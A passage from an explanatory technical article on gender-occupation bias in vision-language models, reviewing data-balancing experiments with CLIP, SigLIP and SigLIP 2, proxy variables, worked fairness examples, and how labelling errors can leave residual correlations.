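The second test measures something closer to demographic parity. The team showed the models photographs of faces from FairFace and UTKFace, and of people in more varied scenes from MIAP. For each photograph, a model chose between the name of an occupation and an empty caption. For each occupation, the team averaged its probability over all men and over all women, then took the absolute difference between the two averages. They then averaged these differences over all occupations.

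Longer training on the original data increased this association bias. Balancing reduced it, but adding proxies gave a worse result than balancing gender and occupation alone. Timing also had a different effect on association bias, which rose or fell gradually with the share of training spent on balanced data, whether those data came first or last. A short period of fine-tuning therefore has much less effect on it, and Alabdulmohsin and colleagues recommend balancing the data from the start.

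The models did not achieve this by losing the ability to recognise gender. Models trained on the three versions showed no statistically significant difference in performance at labelling people as "man" or "woman".

The team also trained SigLIP models, which learn to judge separately whether each image and caption match. These models saw 10 billion examples from a subset of WebLI with better-matched captions. SigLIP does not give calibrated probabilities, so the test was different. The model received one random photograph of a man and one of a woman, and chose which of them showed a person with a given occupation. The gap is the difference between how often it chose the man and how often it chose the woman. The table gives the largest gap for any occupation, in percentage points:

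| Photographs | Original data | Balanced with proxies | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairFace | 38.8 | 29.9 | 23% |
| UTKFace | 38.2 | 33.7 | 12% |
| MIAP | 28.4 | 20.5 | 28% |

On FairFace, the model trained on the original data chose the favoured gender about 69% of the time for its most biased occupation. After balancing, this fell to 65%, so most of the bias remained. The balanced data included proxies, which had increased association bias in the CLIP models, so balancing without them might have worked better.

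A gap of zero on either test would not prove independence. The CLIP test compares average scores and the SigLIP test compares pairs. If men's and women's scores for an occupation were distributed like the two loan applicant groups' scores in the earlier example, both gaps would be zero, but a search for people scoring above 0.6 would return only one gender.

### Effects on the quality of the models

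Balancing improved the CLIP models' average performance at classifying images but made them worse at matching images with captions. Both effects were statistically significant. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues traced both to the number of people in the training data. Balancing removed about a quarter of the objects that a detector had labelled "adult". Few images in ImageNet, a standard classification test, show people, whereas about 40% of the images in COCO, a standard test of caption matching, have captions that mention them.

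To check this explanation, the team randomly dropped images or captions containing people, without balancing anything. Classification improved and caption matching deteriorated in the same way. Replacing words such as "female" and "she" with neutral ones, instead of dropping the examples, largely avoided the change.

With SigLIP, balancing slightly improved all six quality measures. For example, ImageNet accuracy without task-specific training rose from 77.0% to 77.5%, and the correct COCO caption appeared among the top five 87.1% of the time, up from 86.0%. The SigLIP experiment also used better-matched captions and ten times as many training examples, so it does not show which change removed the harm.

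### How an unbalanced proxy restores dependence

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues use a causal diagram to explain why balancing gender and occupation may not be enough. In the diagram, occupation, gender and a proxy all influence the image. Balancing removes the link between gender and occupation, but gender still correlates with the proxy, which affects the parts of the image that a model uses to recognise the occupation. Gender is therefore still connected to the prediction through the proxy.

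Their example is a model that associates pilots with men because cockpits look like machines, and machines appear with men elsewhere in the data. Suppose a dataset contains 100 men and 100 women, and every picture of a pilot shows machinery:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots | 20 | 20 |
| Others, with machinery | 40 | 8 |
| Others, without machinery | 40 | 72 |

Gender and being a pilot are independent. But a model that uses only machinery to predict who is a pilot gives each of the 88 pictures with machinery a score of 40/88, or 0.45, and all others zero. The average score is then 0.27 for men and 0.13 for women. If 24 male and 24 female non-pilots appeared with machinery, the averages would be equal.

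An ideal model that also used visible gender would score each of the 60 men pictured with machinery 0.33, because 20 of them are pilots, and each of the 28 women with machinery 0.71. Its average score would be 0.2 in both groups, because an ideal predictor's average score in any group it can identify equals that group's true rate. The paper's claim that a proxy makes the average prediction differ between groups therefore does not hold for this model. The scores still depend on gender, however, and at a threshold of 0.5 the model would label 28 women and no men as pilots.

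Balancing the proxy removes this route, but only if the list of proxies is complete. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues warn that balancing an incomplete list can increase the dependence. This could happen if two proxies shift the scores in opposite directions and the engineer balances only one of them. The diagram in their paper also assumes that occupation and proxy are unrelated after balancing, but in real pictures managers may still carry briefcases more often than other people.

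These warnings may explain why proxies increased association bias in the experiments. The team attributes the increase to the extra conditions, which they say competed with the original ones when M4 could not satisfy them all. This fits poorly with their statement that they chose a sampling rate at which the conditions could still be satisfied. They did not test the explanations separately.

### Digits with coloured noise

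Schrouff and colleagues tested balancing on tasks where they controlled the dependence. They used the same weights as reweighing, or discarded examples to the same effect. Their main fairness measure was equalized odds, which requires decisions to be independent of s among people with the same label. The share of people with y = 1 who receive a yes must be the same in every group, and so must the share of people with y = 0 who receive a yes. They measured departures from equalized odds by computing the difference between the groups' average outputs for each label and averaging the two differences.

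When labels are independent of s, equalized odds implies demographic parity, because each group's overall rate of positive predictions is an average of its rates for the two labels, with the same weights in every group. If the two labels are also equally common, the parity gap cannot exceed the equalized-odds gap.

The first task was to tell whether a handwritten digit was below 5. The team replaced the top of each image with red or blue noise, and s is the colour. The noise was red for 95% of the digits below 5 and 10% of the rest. The team then tested the models on images where colour and digit were unrelated.

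Two further versions were harder. In one, a green cross appeared on the left or right, and its position also correlated with the digit. In the other, the colour depended on both y and s, taking one value if either was 1 and the other if both were 0. Schrouff and colleagues call such features entangled.

They also used Amazon reviews, where the task was to predict whether readers had voted a review helpful. To create two artificial groups, they added "xxxx" to common words such as "the" in some reviews and "yyyy" in others. The table gives results for all these tasks. "Worst group" is the model's accuracy on the combination of label and s where it did worst.

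| Task | Training data | Accuracy, training distribution | Accuracy, no correlation | Worst group | Equalized-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Original | 0.937 | 0.717 | 0.380 | 0.539 |
| Digits | Balanced | 0.871 | 0.880 | 0.836 | 0.018 |
| Digits with cross | Balanced | 0.769 | 0.647 | 0.555 | 0.094 |
| Entangled digits | Balanced | 0.903 | 0.672 | 0.000 | 0.554 |
| Reviews | Equal label shares only | 0.658 | 0.558 | 0.092 | 0.542 |
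| Reviews | Balanced | 0.574 | 0.583 | 0.399 | 0.060 |

When the team trained the model on balanced data from the simple digits, they could not recover the colour from its internal representation at better than chance. The labels in this test were about equally common, so the parity gap was also small, at most about 0.018.

Balancing colour against digit weakened the green cross's correlation with the colour from −0.60 to −0.16, but the cross was still correlated with the digit. The model relied partly on the cross, and its accuracy fell when the cross no longer predicted the digit.

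The worst failure was on the entangled digits. In training, one colour never appeared with y = 1. In the test, colour depended on s alone, and the model misclassified almost every example that had this colour and y = 1.

That test changed how the colours arose between training and testing, but entangled features can also violate parity without such a change. In an appendix, Schrouff and colleagues let y and s be independent, each equal to 1 half of the time. The model sees only x, which is 1 if y or s is 1. Of the three equally likely combinations with x = 1, two have y = 1, so the best prediction of the probability that y = 1 is 2/3. When x = 0, it is 0. Everyone in the group s = 1 has x = 1 and scores 2/3, while half of the group s = 0 scores 2/3 and the other half scores 0. The average scores are 2/3 and 1/3, a gap of 1/3, although the labels satisfy parity and the model makes the best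 possible predictions from x.

### When balancing is enough

Schrouff and colleagues divide the information in an input into three parts. One relates only to the label, like the shape of a digit. Another relates only to s, like the noise in the first task. The third mixes the two. They prove that balancing gives a model with the same accuracy however strongly s and y correlate, and that no other model does better, if two conditions hold in the original data:

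1. Among examples with the same label, the part related only to the label does not vary with s.
2. Within each group, the other parts reveal nothing about the label or the part related only to it.

The simple digits meet both conditions. The reviews violate the first, and the cross and the entangled colour violate the second because they reveal something about the label within a group. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. The proof concerns an ideal model, whereas a trained network must also learn to ignore the parts it does not need.

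For demographic parity itself, the appendix needs only the first condition, provided that the model uses only the part related to the label. In the balanced data, the share of a group in which this part takes a particular value x is

P(x | y = 1, s) × P(y = 1) + P(x | y = 0, s) × P(y = 0)

Balancing makes the label shares the same in every group. By the first condition, the other factors do not depend on s either. Therefore x has the same distribution in every group, and so does any decision based on x.

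The successful model satisfies parity in the balanced data. In the original data, a model whose decisions depend on s only through the label has a parity gap equal to the gap in the labels times the difference between its true and false positive rates. For the digits, the gap in the original labels is about 0.85 and the difference in rates is about 0.76, so the successful model would have a parity gap of about 0.65 on the original images, even though the colour itself does not influence its decisions.

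Balancing only the label shares does not guarantee this and can make the groups less equal in size. Suppose a quarter of all pictures show pilots, all of them men, and a third of the other pictures show men. Half of all the pictures then show men. If an engineer increases the weight of the pilot pictures until they make up half of the collection, the share of pictures showing men rises to two thirds.

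### Balancing does not delete a causal link

Schrouff and colleagues prove that balanced data do not always look like data from a world in which s had no influence on y. Balancing can create a correlation that is absent from both the original data and that world.

The problem arises when the input and s both influence the label. Suppose reviewers in two groups write equally well, but readers favour the group s = 1. The last column applies the reweighing formula:

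| | Reviews | Voted helpful | Weighted reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| s = 1, well written | 100 | 100 | 67 |
| s = 1, badly written | 100 | 50 | 133 |
| s = 0, well written | 100 | 50 | 133 |
| s = 0, badly written | 100 | 0 | 67 |

After weighting, half of the reviews in each group have a helpful vote, but well-written reviews now make up only a third of the group s = 1 and two thirds of the other. This is because equalizing the votes required giving more weight to unhelpful reviews in the first group, which are badly written, and to helpful reviews in the second, which are well written.

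A model that accepts every well-written review satisfies parity on the original data but has a gap of −0.33 on the balanced data. If readers had stopped favouring one group, the quality of writing in each group would not have changed. Schrouff and colleagues found the same effect in a simulation. After balancing, a chi-square test detected no dependence between the label and s, but strong dependence between the input and s, even though they had generated the input and s independently of each other.

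In the review experiment, balancing reduced the equalized-odds gap from 0.542 to 0.060, but the model's accuracy was only 0.574 on its own training distribution. Balancing had distorted the relation between the text and the artificial groups, so the best model for the balanced data was not the best for other distributions.

### Adding a penalty to balanced data

Regularisation adds a penalty to the training objective. Schrouff and colleagues penalised the maximum mean discrepancy, a kernel-based measure of the distance between two groups' output distributions. In the review example, a penalty on dependence between predictions and s would not change the writing-based model on the original data. On the balanced data, the same penalty would make the model rely less on writing quality, because balancing had made quality depend on the group.

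In the experiments on Amazon reviews, balancing interfered with the penalties. Without balancing, medium to strong penalties kept accuracy nearly constant as the correlation between label and group changed. When the data were also balanced, accuracy was less stable under medium penalties and lower overall than with similar penalties alone.

For the digits, the team instead penalised dependence among examples with the same label. The penalty made little difference on the simple digits, where balancing had already worked, but it greatly improved the worst group's accuracy on the entangled digits. With the green cross, however, that accuracy fell to chance, probably because the penalty pushed the model to rely on the cross alone.

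If the penalty makes the prediction independent of s within each label and the data are balanced, the model satisfies demographic parity. A penalty on overall dependence also gives parity if it succeeds, but it does not guarantee equalized odds. In the appendix's counterexample, the prediction, the label and s are all binary. Every pair is independent, but any two determine the third, as in the gerrymandered classifier that accepts only people whose two attributes differ.

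### Hair colour in celebrity photographs

Schrouff and colleagues also tested balancing on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, where they did not know the causal structure. The label was blond hair, which about half of the women but only 7% of the men had. They evaluated every model on balanced data:

| Training | Accuracy | Worst group | Equalized-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 0.791 | 0.314 | 0.243 |
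| Balanced data | 0.839 | 0.674 | 0.125 |
| Balanced data, after training on ImageNet | 0.874 | 0.726 | 0.111 |
| Original data with penalty | 0.813 | 0.146 | 0.001 |

Balancing the data halved the equalized-odds gap, but larger networks trained on the balanced photographs still encoded gender. Pretraining on ImageNet raised accuracy but barely changed the gap, so Schrouff and colleagues doubt that a poor internal representation was the main cause. The penalty nearly eliminated the gap, but the worst group's accuracy fell sharply. Both would happen if the model rarely recognised blond hair in either gender.

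They interpret the collapse as a sign of another confounder, like the green cross. The evidence is indirect, since none of the 39 other attributes in CelebA showed a major correlation that could explain the result. Many small correlations, or an unrecorded attribute, could have the same effect.

### Balancing in released models

Google DeepMind used this kind of balancing in SigLIP 2, but the published figures cover only half of the intended effect. Tschannen and colleagues measured representation bias as the tendency to associate random objects with one gender. The table compares models of the same size and image resolution, in percentage points:

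| Parameters in the image network | Resolution | SigLIP | SigLIP 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 86 million | 256 | 35.6 | 19.4 |
| 303 million | 256 | 35.5 | 7.3 |
| 400 million | 224 | 33.3 | 7.4 |
| 400 million | 384 | 33.9 | 7.5 |

A bias of 35.5 means that the model associated a random image with men about 85.5% of the time, and a bias of 7.3 means that it did so about 57% of the time. The largest SigLIP 2 model, with a billion parameters, had a bias of 7.9 or 4.9, depending on the resolution.

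The reduction is large, but SigLIP 2 also had new training objectives and a different mixture of languages, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of balancing. Tschannen and colleagues observe that larger models tend to be less biased. The difference may also come from a final stage of training that only the smallest models had, on examples selected by a teacher model trained on a separate curated dataset. Representation bias is sensitive to the data used last in training, so this stage may have undone part of the improvement.

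The paper reports no figure for association bias between gender and occupation. Of the two bias measures, association bias is closer to demographic parity, and balancing reduced it less in the earlier experiments.

Adding more data does not seem to substitute for balancing it. Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025) trained SigLIP models on up to 100 billion different image-text pairs in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*. The additional data improved results for less common languages and cultures but did not affect representation bias or the association between gender and occupation.

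One should not expect balancing by gender to protect a model from other misleading cues. Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, tested 194 public models without further training. In one test, UrbanCars, models classify a car as a city or country type when both the background and a nearby object may suggest the wrong answer. A large SigLIP 2 model scored 73.6% on its worst combination of car, background and object, compared with 86.4% for a smaller SigLIP model. These two models differ in several respects, so balancing is not necessarily the cause of the gap. Across all the models, size correlated with worst-group accuracy on CelebA (0.48), which has one misleading attribute, but not on UrbanCars (0.05), which has two.

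### How much bias comes from direct correlations

In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) labelled the perceived gender of about 200 million people in LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned images. For each of more than 2,000 social categories, such as "sailor", they calculated the share of women in matching images that showed only women or only men. They then compared these shares with the gender associations of models trained on LAION-400M or similar data.

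Direct correlations in the data linearly explained 57% to 71% of the variation in a CLIP model's bias across categories, depending on the test images, and about 64% for two versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion. This supports the idea that these correlations matter and that removing them should help.

The 60% to 70% figure describes how well the data predict which categories have more bias than others, not how much bias balancing would remove. If a model associated every category somewhat more strongly with men, the fit would be just as good, but balancing the categories might leave that common shift in place. Girrbach and colleagues did not train models on rebalanced data. They suggest that indirect correlations explain part of the remaining variation, for example when a word often appears beside another word linked to gender.

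### Errors in the inferred attributes

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues inferred the gender and occupation of people in these web images from an image classifier and a caption search, not from self-reports. The two methods can conflict: one caption described a sleeping male doctor, but the image classifier returned "perceived woman" and no occupation for that picture.

Labelling errors can leave a substantial correlation in data that appear balanced. Suppose a collection has 900 pictures of male pilots and 100 of female pilots, and a classifier labels 95% of each gender correctly. It labels 140 pilots as women, of whom 95 are women, and 860 as men, of whom 855 are men. If an engineer gives the two labelled groups equal weight, women make up only 34% of the pilots instead of the intended 50%. If women make up half of the people in other occupations, being a pilot is still correlated with being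 male in the "balanced" data.

An accuracy of 95% is realistic for current classifiers. Girrbach and colleagues' classifier reached 97% on their own test images and 90% to 95% on two other datasets. When people checked its labels, they found no case where it confused men with women, but it sometimes assigned a gender based on clothing when the person was mostly hidden. If clothing also indicates occupation, these errors depend on the outcome, and the engineer cannot correct for them with a single error rate.

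The CLIP experiments compared the same architectures trained on different versions of the data, so they can show that balancing by inferred labels changed the models. But they cannot separate the remaining bias caused by labelling errors from the bias the models would have learned even from perfectly balanced data.

*Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks*, a 2025 study of how spurious features distort evaluations of gender bias, describes a test that ranks images by how well they match prompts such as "This is a photo of a [occupation]". The test sets contain equal numbers of women and men, and the results are averaged over five random samples. The images of women and men may still differ in other ways. If more men than women were pictured outdoors, a model that associated farmers with fields would appear to associate farmers with men.
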